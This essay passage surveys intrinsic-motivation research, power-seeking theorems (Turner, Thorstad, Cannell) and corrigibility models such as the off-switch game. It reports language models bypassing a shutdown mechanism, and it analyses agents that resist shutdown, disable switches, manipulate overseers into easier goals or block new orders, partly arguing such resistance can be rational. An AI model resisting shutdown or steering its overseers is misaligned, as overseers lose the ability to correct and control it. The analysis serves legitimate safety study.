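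The researchers edited the agents' notes to find out what had helped. The island starts with enough blocks for only two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, it built two towers instead of six, and its results on the other tasks did not change. Six agents had also discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown in the middle of a jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. Without its notes on this, one agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the peak.

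Practice could also hurt performance. One agent had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting this false belief made its towers taller. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any built by an agent with no experience.

The edits are good evidence that the agents learned useful things and that the benefit came through their notes. They don't show that curiosity was the best way to learn, because the comparison agents had no practice. Thirty hours of taking random actions, maximising empowerment or practising made-up tasks might have worked as well or better. The agents also had no formula to maximise. Their idea of what was interesting came from their instructions and from a language model trained on a great deal of human writing. The island was reset every hour, so an agent that lost its ring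 got it back, which makes the experiment closer to reward-free exploration than to the office robot's morning.

Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026) quotes Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who was impressed but wanted more evidence about the cognition behind the behaviour. For preparing for a task, however, the later results matter more than whether the agents were really playing.

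According to Agarwal (2026), in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language*, researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology found that a virtual robot learned language twice as fast with curiosity as without it.

### Tests of practice without reward

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) made it easier to compare drives directly. It has twelve tasks for three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. In the standard test, an agent practises for two million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then has 100,000 steps to learn a task using a reward for that task. Laskin and colleagues tested eight methods and found that all made progress but none solved the benchmark.

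A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported nearly optimal scores for agents that learned from images. It also found that the critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow from each state, did not transfer easily to new tasks after training on an intrinsic reward, presumably because it had learned to predict novelty instead of the new task's reward. An agent can therefore learn how to move from this kind of training without learning which states are useful for a later task.

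Researchers still use the benchmark to compare drives. In *SEMDICE* (2025), a new method for maximising state entropy reached the highest entropy for all three bodies and adapted to tasks faster than methods based on prediction error and similar rewards. This is better evidence for state entropy than the correlations in Crafter, because the agents practised with different drives and then faced the same tasks. However, SEMDICE also differs from the other methods in how it learns, so the drive may not explain all of its advantage.

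Recent work uses harder tests of adaptation. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) trained agents on goals they set for themselves, then trained them for up to a billion more steps in 2,048 unfamiliar environments. These agents did better than agents trained from scratch and agents that had first learned skills with DIAYN. DIAYN gave only a slight early advantage on some tests, and that advantage soon disappeared. On the two hardest sets of small grid worlds, every method solved fewer than 80% of the tasks, and agents that had not practiced on self-set goals solved at most 60%.

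*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) tests agents that must act on a new reward function without further training. Its method matched or beat earlier ones in five of ten sets of tasks, so no single method yet prepares an agent best for everything. Like the island experiment, these tests measure how well an agent performs once it has a task, but not any damage it did while practising.

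## Whether reward maximisers seek control anyway

Curiosity and empowerment both give an agent something to pursue before it has a goal. If nearly every goal would lead an agent to seek control, it could start by seeking control and lose little by ignoring the goals. This idea rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which many different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as survival and acquiring resources. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, uses this thesis to argue for empowerment.

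### Cannell's argument

Cannell's first premise is that plans for very different goals start with similar steps. Someone who hopes to write novels in forty years and someone who hopes to breed horses both benefit from staying healthy, earning money and making friends now. Cannell holds that agents' plans coincide more the further ahead they look, and that agents that didn't discount the future at all would all start by taking as much control as they could. The second premise is that agents can estimate their control well enough to act on it, even where they can't calculate it exactly. Cannell concludes that empowerment is the best stand-in for a long-term goal that nobody can specify, and proposes that AI systems maximise people's empowerment instead of their own.

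Cannell cites the behavioural empowerment hypothesis as support. He also argues that a human brain goes through roughly 10¹¹ of its fastest cycles between birth and having children, far too many for it to plan directly for reproduction. He allows for exceptions, mainly sexual attraction and the feelings that bind families. These exceptions matter because people give up money, sleep and freedom to raise children, which would be a mistake if control were their ultimate goal.

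The first premise depends on the agent being patient, as Cannell accepts. Suppose a robot has a token worth 1, which it can spend at any time for a reward equal to the token's current value. The value grows by 10% a step, and the robot has 20 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, saving until the end is worth 2.41 now, so the robot saves. With γ = 0.9, saving is worth only 0.82, so it spends the token at once. The robot is indifferent at γ ≈ 0.909, where discounting cancels growth. Cannell therefore proposes learning people's short-term preferences directly and using empowerment only for the long term, where preferences are hardest to specify.

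Patient agents can also need different things. A master key helps with most goals inside a building, and a van helps with most goals outside it, so an agent choosing between them needs some idea of its goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes from a formal analysis that the claim that agents with different goals converge on seeking power has some truth to it, but may be of limited use for prediction because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give.

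The evidence for the second premise is mixed. With a few steps of lookahead, an agent maximising empowerment swung up a pendulum almost as directly as a controller given that goal. But empowerment also favoured seven useless switches over routes to four goals. Cannell recognises the problem that the Rubik's cube illustrated, noting that some short string of characters would give anyone who typed it control of a cryptocurrency fortune. Cannell expects any highly capable AI to need a realistic model of its own abilities, which would fix the problem.

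Such a model would handle the string but not the switches, which anyone can flip. The convergence claim is about the ability to achieve goals, and empowerment measures that ability only where the distinguishable outcomes are roughly the same as the useful ones. A proof that most goals favour control, in the sense of being able to achieve goals, would not by itself show that they favour high empowerment.

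### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and their co-authors supplied a proof of that kind. They had to define "most reward functions", since there are infinitely many and any percentage depends on the prior. They call the set of reward functions made by reassigning one function's numbers to the states in every possible way its orbit. They say that most reward functions favour action a over action b if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour a as strictly favour b.

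Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or climb the stairs and settle in one of two rooms. It maximises its long-run average reward, and the three possible endings are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Switching off is best in two of the six possible orders, and climbing the stairs is best in the other four. With ten rooms upstairs, switching off would be best in only one-eleventh of the possible orders.

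The proof works by pairing reward functions. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice, swapping the reward for switching off with the reward for the first room makes climbing the stairs best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour switching off cannot outnumber those that favour the stairs. Here they are outnumbered, because some reward functions favour the stairs both before and after the swap.

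The swap works because the options upstairs include a copy of the option of being off, with the same pattern but different states. For agents that discount the future, the copy has to match step by step. A robot that is off stays in one state forever from the next step on, so the copy needs another state where the robot can do the same, such as the stairs themselves. The two actions must also lead to states that the robot can't reach by any third action. Turner and colleagues say such symmetries are hard to satisfy, and irregular randomness, like a door that sticks one time in ten, can break them.

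The conditions are easier to meet when only average reward counts, because then only the places where an agent can end up, or the loops it can repeat, have to match. Turner and colleagues apply this version to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads to one "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of endings available. Going left is therefore not optimal for most reward functions on the game's states, though few of those functions resemble the game's real score. By contrast, an agent that cares only about the next state has no such tendency, since "off" and "stairs" are equally likely to have the higher reward.

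The average-reward result is not specific to being off. A robot that maximises average reward also tends not to end up standing on any particular floor tile. But it can cross a tile and leave again, whereas permanent shutdown rules out every other ending, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

Even an optimal agent doesn't always move towards more control. Suppose a very patient robot can enter the first or second of three rooms, with one-way doors from the first to the second and from the second to the third. It may stay in any room, and the rooms' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. POWER, the normalised average optimal value defined earlier, is 3/4 in the first room, where the robot can still choose among all three, and 2/3 in the second, where it can choose between two. But a robot that knows its rewards should enter the first room only if that room is the best, which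 has a probability of 1/3, because otherwise it would waste a step. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same figures to show that seeking power can be a detour for most goals.

Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. They expect the main conclusions to extend further, and conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but have proved neither. Later work replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of actions to another if permuting the rewards can switch its choice from the first set to the second. If several permutations do this for every reward function considered, the rule picks the second set for most members of each orbit. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023)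 uses this condition to extend the argument to trained agents.

### From useful to pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results fall well short of what people use them to show. Thorstad separates three claims that often travel together:

1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue power.
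3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The first claim does not imply the second, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad could use money for many things but also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. The third claim is stronger still. Most people want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world.

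Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. His example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely between harmless activities, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the options in the rest of the world, so most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, which seems too easy, or a sensible agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as more or less the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

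The near-duplicate problem affects the theorem as well as empowerment. Suppose Dreamland has 96 states and the building offers four other places to end up. Dreamland then holds the best ending in 96% of permutations. If every dream has the same reward, and the five distinct values are equally likely to be the highest, the figure falls to 20%, the same as for ordinary shutdown. A defender of the theorem can therefore reject Dreamland and still predict that agents will avoid shutdown. But that defence requires judging which outcomes are really different, which counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

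Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Consider an agent that values being shut down at 3, two states in one room at 2, two states in another at 1 and everything else at 0. It will shut itself down, even though most permutations of these values would make it avoid shutdown. The theorem would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with permuted values, but Thorstad doubts that capable agents with reasonable training could have. Thorstad compares them to a person deciding whether to help an old woman across the street. The person could commit many crimes instead, but having more crimes to choose from does not make them more likely to commit one.

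The objection is convincing for states whose value was determined by training. It is weaker for states that training did not cover, since a trained agent may have any of several reward functions that agree on its past but differ on its future. Permuting the undetermined rewards gives a crude prior over those functions, probably too crude for an agent that has learned a great deal about human values. As an example of such learning, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused for the right reasons. Its answer is evidence that the model could recognise the problem when someone pointed it out, but it doesn't show how a system would act while pursuing a cure over thousands of steps.

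A more direct reply looks at particular goals instead of counting reward functions. A robot whose goal is to make coffee can't make it while switched off, whatever goals other robots have. Staying on, or having more money and equipment, would often help with the goals that people commonly give to machines. This supports Thorstad's first claim and, for an agent with only one such goal, the second. How much control the agent seeks then depends on what else it values. Suppose taking every key in the building would raise the robot's chance of making coffee from 0.97 to 1. If its reward function also subtracts 0.05 for locking people out, it leaves the keys alone. Without that penalty, it has a reason to take them, even though its goal is modest.

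The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has tested convergence with a different probability distribution over an agent's possible desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow finds some bias towards keeping options open but no general bias towards dangerous forms of power. Disempowering people might even close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. In reply to critics, Gallow says the analysis uses standard expected utility theory and the most natural distribution, and invites anyone who objects to propose a better one. That seems fair, since a claim about what most agents want has no definite meaning until someone specifies the distribution.

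Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give convergence a more limited role. In a reply to critics, they still hold that it suggests AI systems will seek power and self-preservation, but they list this as one of three difficulties for alignment. The other two are that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones and that alignment techniques have an uninspiring record so far. If AI and human goals already conflict, a general tendency to seek resources is enough to cause trouble, and nobody has to derive the conflict from that tendency.

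*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects one item on the usual list of convergent aims, that a rational agent will protect its present goal from change. It argues that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but a planner that maximises expected reward scores every future with the reward function it has when it chooses. If that function rewards making coffee, a future in which the planner's goal has changed and it makes none scores 0, so it avoids the change.

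### Do universal agents maximise empowerment?

So far, agents have sought control as a by-product of pursuing another goal. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a stronger claim about two theoretical agents. The first is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised reward maximiser, which no real computer could run. Like the knowledge-seeking agents, it considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but it chooses the action with the highest expected reward after examining all possible future sequences.

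The second agent, Self-AIXI, replaces the search with self-prediction. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, called ζ, and raises the weights of those that predict its own actions well. It then takes the action that looks best, assuming it will keep behaving as ζ predicts. If the true environment and a good enough policy are among those it considers, its expected reward eventually matches that of the optimal policy π*.

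Hayashi and Takahashi start from the same kind of estimate that Mohamed and Rezende used, in which a model q guesses which actions came before an outcome. Let h be the agent's history so far, z its next few actions and h′ the longer history that results. Variational empowerment is

max over q of the average of log₂ [q(z|h′) / p(z|h)]

where p(z|h) is the probability of the actions before the outcome is known. Multiplying and dividing by the true probability p(z|h′) splits this into two parts, the mutual information between z and h′, and a penalty for the errors in q. The next step is the decisive one. Hayashi and Takahashi identify p(z|h′) with the optimal policy's action probabilities and q with those of ζ, which gives

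variational empowerment = I(z; h′ | h) − Σ D(π*‖ζ)

Here D is the KL divergence, summed over the steps. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and D shrinks to zero. They conclude that variational empowerment has then reached its maximum, and that AIXI therefore maximises empowerment too, because Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's.

But when D reaches zero, variational empowerment only becomes equal to the mutual information, which can still be small. Similarly, replacing an overconfident network with an accurate one raised the estimate for the robot whose turns sometimes go wrong, but didn't give the robot more control. In a locked storeroom with nothing to do, a perfect estimate would be 0 bits.

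The mutual information in the equation isn't empowerment either. Empowerment uses the action probabilities that maximise mutual information, whereas this equation uses those of the optimal policy. If that policy is deterministic, the history fixes the next action, so the action has no entropy. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so over one step it is zero. Identifying p(z|h′) with the policy also gives zero, even if the policy is random, because for a single action p(z|h′) and p(z|h) both become π*(a|h), and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.

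Over several steps, the information an agent's actions share with the history that follows can be positive without measuring control. Suppose a robot sees a fair coin land and then always turns left for heads and right for tails. Before the toss, its turn is uncertain and shares 1 bit with the history that follows, but that bit comes from the coin.

Hayashi and Takahashi also describe a softened agent that chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to its expected reward. If two actions lead to different outcomes but have the same expected reward, the agent's choice between them carries 1 bit of information. If one action's expected reward is higher by 5, the choice carries about 0.06 bits. The choice therefore carries less information when it matters more to the agent, which is strange for a measure of the agent's drive for control.

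A simple case shows that the conclusion itself is false. Suppose a sealed booth gives a reward of 1 at every step whatever its occupant does, while an open hall gives 0.9. An AIXI agent that has learned these facts enters the booth, where its empowerment is 0, and stays. Hayashi and Takahashi themselves imagine two regions with equal short-term reward, one of which offers more control. They say that an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more control. A far-sighted reward maximiser would prefer that region too if the extra control led to more reward later. Otherwise, only the empowerment seeker would prefer it, as expected if the two agents have different objectives.

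The original Self-AIXI has no penalty term. Hayashi and Takahashi add one, weighted by λ, that compares ζ with an optimal policy the agent doesn't yet know. They describe λ as positive in one place and negative in another. The sign matters because, in their formula, a positive λ lowers the score of exactly those actions that the optimal policy favours more than ζ does. These problems don't affect their broader observation that a universal reward maximiser will often gain by keeping its options open. It would do so for the sake of reward, which is the ordinary thesis of instrumental convergence.

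### Control as a means and as an end

An agent that wants control as a means to a goal will give it up when the goal requires, while an agent that wants control for its own sake will give some up only to get more. The two can behave identically for a long time. In the token example, a patient reward maximiser saves for 20 steps and then spends everything. An empowerment maximiser would save in the same way, because having more tokens lets it bring about more outcomes, but it would have no reason to make the final purchase.

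Empowerment and reward maximisers diverge sooner in the rooms with one-way doors. With a horizon of two steps, the first room offers 1.58 bits of empowerment and the second offers 1 bit, so an empowerment maximiser enters the first room and stays there. Its average reward is 1/2, whatever it later learns about the goal. A patient agent that knows the rewards goes to the best room and averages 3/4, even though it has no control if that is the third room.

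Cannell's conclusion goes further than the premises here. If all long-term plans begin by gathering control, control is a good proxy for the beginning of a plan. It isn't a guide to when the agent should stop gathering control or what it should use that control for, which is where the novelist and the horse breeder differ. This may do little harm to an agent that is waiting for a goal, provided something makes it switch objectives when the goal arrives. Maximising empowerment doesn't include such a switch. With a goal prior the switch is built in, because an option's value comes from the reward the agent would get by using it.

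An agent that wants control only as a means may still seek a great deal of it. If its reward function gives one point for every paper clip, more resources are always useful, and it may do best to keep gathering them until very late. If a robot's goal can be completed, such as making one cup of coffee, further resources are useful only for the small chance that they prevent a failure. Maximising empowerment, like making paper clips, is a goal that can never be completed, although each doubling of the number of options adds only one bit of empowerment.

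### When an agent would accept its own end

A destroyed agent has one possible future, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Since empowerment is never negative, an agent that maximises its total empowerment over time can't gain from being destroyed, and it loses whenever it would otherwise have had any control. Self-preservation therefore follows directly from the objective, with no need to count goals. But an agent that maximises its mean empowerment would still risk destruction for enough extra options. As with the earlier coin flip, it would give up four certain options for a gamble in which destruction and having more than 16 options are equally likely.

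A reward maximiser values survival only for the rewards it makes possible, and whether it tries to survive can depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter study agents like AIXI whose predicted probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, and prove that for a reward maximiser, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. If rewards range from −1 to 0, an agent that knows its environment will therefore seek death.

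For example, suppose a robot expects a reward of 0.6 per step and has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Staying alive is worth 6 and death is worth 0. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward it receives while alive, staying alive is worth −4, so it prefers to die. In a world without death, the same subtraction would not change its choices. A designer who subtracts a little reward at every step to make a robot hurry could cause this by accident if the robot's task turned out to be impossible.

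A reward maximiser also accepts being shut down permanently if being off is the state its goal rewards most. Uncertainty about the goal can delay this. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its goal is to be permanently off and a 10% chance that it is to make coffee, and achieving the true goal earns a reward of 1. If it will never learn more, it switches itself off and expects 0.9. If it can find out its goal in one step, losing 0.05 of reward, it stays on and expects 0.95, because it can still switch off later but could never switch itself back on. When a person tries to switch such an agent off, its response depends on what it learns from the attempt.

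Finally, an agent can value things that happen after it shuts down. During a power cut, a robot might use the last of its charge either to guide people out of the building or to light the stairs. If the lights give everyone a 0.9 chance of getting out safely and the robot's guidance gives them a 0.7 chance, a robot whose reward depends on their safety will give its charge to the lights, provided its plan counts rewards that come after its own shutdown. If its designers treat being off as worth 0 whatever happens to the people, it will keep the charge for itself.

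## Learning the goal and accepting correction

A prior over possible goals gives an agent a reason to find out which goal is the real one, but empowerment does not, because its formula contains no goals.

Suppose the office robot will never receive its order, but the staff have left a note in the corridor saying where the morning's job is. Reading the note raises the robot's expected reward from 0.5, the value of going to the kitchen, to 1, provided it tries the storeroom door again if it sticks. Reading the note does not change the robot's empowerment. An empowerment maximiser would have a reason to read a note only if doing so increased the robot's control, for instance by giving it the code to a locked door.

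### What an answer is worth

Before looking at a piece of evidence *e*, such as the answer to a question, an agent can calculate what the evidence is worth:

value = Σ P(e) [max over π of E(V^π | e)] − max over π of E(V^π)

This extends the value of learning the goal, defined earlier, to evidence that may reveal only part of it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative if learning is free and the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that real agents may not meet these conditions. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free evidence because it might be misleading.

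A question can be informative without being valuable. If the staff will answer only one question, asking whether the job is in the kitchen gives the robot 1 bit of information and raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. Asking whether the job is in the lobby gives 0.72 bits and raises the chance to 0.7. Asking which of eight equally popular mugs the staff prefer gives 3 bits but doesn't help the robot choose a room.

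*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to assistants based on language models. Its method, REVOIR, has a model list what the user might mean and weigh each possibility. It then simulates the user's answers to a question, estimates how much they would improve the assistant's performance, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, REVOIR often acted first. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked less when they reasoned more.

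Another language model simulated the users in these experiments, so real people might find the questions more or less annoying than the method assumed. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation that weighs the stakes of a decision against the effort of answering.

### The off-switch game

A person who reaches for the off switch also provides evidence about the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain about U, the value of a certain action to that person. The robot can bypass the switch and act, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows U, either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

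Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting beats the robot's next best choice by

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}

Here Δ is 4, the smaller of 6 and 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

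This depends on the person's choice being connected to U. If lightning had a 40% chance of disabling the robot whatever the action was worth, waiting in the storm would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The robot would do better to protect itself from the lightning and act. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly treats a shutdown request as a credible signal that should raise an agent's estimate of the chance of a rare catastrophe.

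We can also score the same choices by empowerment, assuming the robot has four options while it is on and one possible future once it is off.

| | Bypass the switch and act | Switch itself off | Let the person decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Expected empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1.2 bits |

The empowerment maximiser bypasses the switch, and would do so even if the harm to the person from a bad action were 1,000 instead of 10. It would wait only if the person's approval gave it more control. For example, if the person gave keys to robots that waited, the keys would have to raise its empowerment above 3.33 bits, or about ten options, for it to wait.

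In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent which considers its goal settled will treat human oversight as an obstacle, because a veto can stop it from achieving the goal. Caring about human welfare doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to avoid vetoes, since the agent can make a veto less likely without hurting anyone. Clark accepts that the incentive can reverse for an agent that is truly uncertain about its goal.

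Language models sometimes resist shutdown when they have a task to finish. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models learned that starting their next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes bypassed the shutdown mechanism and kept working. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's messages.

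### When the person is wrong or poorly informed

If the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, so the robot should wait as long as ε is below 0.4. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. In that case, a robot that is 99% sure its action is good will not defer to someone who errs 2% of the time.

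When the stakes are unequal, deference can stop being worthwhile at an even lower error rate. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and letting a perfectly reliable Alice decide is worth 40.5. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, Rob does better to book without asking than to defer to her. Neth adds that Rob can still value learning her answer. With a 2% error rate, he would lose nothing by listening to her, but would book the hotel whatever she said.

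People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the probability π(U) that the person permits an action rise smoothly with U. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

π′(U) measures how sensitive the person's choice is to U, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The robot is therefore more willing to defer when it is uncertain and the person is discerning, and less willing when it has a strong opinion. This is sometimes reasonable, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

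A designer could encourage deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that, unless the person giving orders is rational, a robot can do better by sometimes disobeying than by obeying every order.

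Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person's rationality is limited, a robot will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. A single best estimate, like the one a standard neural network provides, is not enough. They also show that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare makes them look less rational than they are, because they may choose differently each time.

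Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. The user knows whether their operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which of the two its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

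| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a user with the old system should refuse and a user with the new one should agree, for an average payoff of 1. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by running old-system code without asking and requesting permission only for new-system code. If it could tell the user which code it had, the user could make the right decision every time, for an average of 2, and the assistant would have no reason to bypass them. But Garber and colleagues prove that more limited communication can sometimes make the assistant defer less, and so can giving the user more information.

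### When the agent has nothing left to learn

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by asking an infallible person, and loses by asking anyone who might wrongly refuse. An uncertain robot may also bypass the switch if it has another way to learn the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch and discover the true value of U through an investigation that reduces the payoff by 1. This would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, while deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time would be worth 4. A capable agent that expects to learn what people want by watching them may therefore resist shutdown now so that it can act on what it learns later.

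If the agent's eventual conclusion is right, its resistance to correction may be good for people by their own standards. But it may become dangerously confident of something false. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so if the agent's prior gives zero probability to the action being harmful, it will treat any attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error could have this effect. A robot can choose a safe option worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. A robot with this error takes the risky option whatever the person says, and ignores the shutdown button. In the 5% of cases where the error and the bad outcome coincide, the person loses 50. This reduces the average payoff by 2.5, which is more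 than the person can ever gain from the game. If the designers program the robot to obey the button regardless of its calculations, the person can secure an average of 0.9. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the button, the average is negative again.

Neth objects that specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard as writing down the right reward function, which designers hoped to avoid by making the agent uncertain about its goal. A broad prior is easier to write than an exact reward function, but the agent also needs the right assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their goals, and adding more goals to the prior doesn't supply those.

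### Steering towards an easy goal

The office robot's incentive to talk the staff into wanting coffee is an example of a wider problem. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates it with an agent that doesn't know whether it should value cakes or deaths and considers both equally likely. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which it should value.

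The agent should ask. It is equally likely to learn that it should bake one cake, which would be worth 1, or cause three deaths, which would be worth 3, so asking is worth 2 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth only 1.5, because there is a half chance that it is wrong. But a badly designed agent might judge its future actions by its present values, which are split between the two possible goals. By those values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, whatever the answer turns out to be. Asking is then worth only 1 on average, so the agent prefers to cause three deaths without asking.

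Correcting this mistake isn't enough. Suppose the agent already knows that the programmers will say "cake", but its values change only when it hears the answer. Asking is worth 1, because it will then bake one cake. Not asking leaves its values divided and is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question. If cakes were the easier option, it would be eager to ask, even if it had to give up some reward to hear the answer.

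*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) found such behaviour in a small simulation. An agent could collect money, worth 10 if its goal was to be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its goal was to be a doctor. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The agent was supposed to adopt the career its mother recommended, but asking either parent changed its goal. When it knew that both would say "doctor", it asked neither and took the money. Because it still gave each career equal weight, it valued this at 4.9, but by the correct goal it earned −0.1. When it knew its mother would say "banker", it walked over to ask her before taking the money, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9.

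An agent that maximises empowerment to stay ready for a task has no reason to prefer an easy goal, but it may have a reason to avoid being given any goal. Suppose its designers plan to replace its objective with a coffee-making task at eight. The agent would judge that plan by its present objective, which is empowerment. Making coffee would keep it in the kitchen, where it would have less control than in the corridor, so it would do better to block the order.

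### Proposed repairs

Armstrong's first remedy is a rule called conservation of expected ethics. Whatever action the agent takes, the probability it later gives each goal must, on average, equal the probability it gives that goal now. The agent can still learn, but it can't expect to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. For example, if it knows the programmers will say "cake", it must already value cake.

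The rule has a loophole, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it wants its own side to lose. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half either way, so reversing the goal obeys the rule. But it also gives the agent an easier goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. To close the loophole, Armstrong requires the rule to hold given any fact, such as which side the agent is playing.

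One way to satisfy this condition is to make the goal depend on something the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues compare telling an agent to pursue the goal that was written in an envelope an hour ago with telling it to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour. In the second case, the agent can write its own goal. A third instruction is to pursue the goal that people would have written if they had never turned the agent on. In the career simulation, Armstrong and colleagues made the goal whatever the mother would have said if asked, and the agent collected the money or the stethoscope directly, according to that answer. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches a similar result for agents that treat people's feedback as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function. Such agents have a reason to make the feedback more informative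 but not to distort it.

This protection makes it harder for people to change the goal. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify the learning process while it is running, the agent can almost certainly manipulate it. A robot that follows instructions sealed in an envelope at seven won't manipulate the staff afterwards, but it also won't respond if they change their minds.

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* suggests a speed limit on changes to the goal distribution, but this could even allow manipulation while blocking an honest order. If we measure the change by KL divergence, moving the office robot's prior to certainty about the kitchen takes 1 bit, while moving it to certainty about the lobby takes 2.32 bits. Under a limit of 1 bit, the robot could talk the staff into wanting coffee but could not fully accept a real order to work in the lobby.

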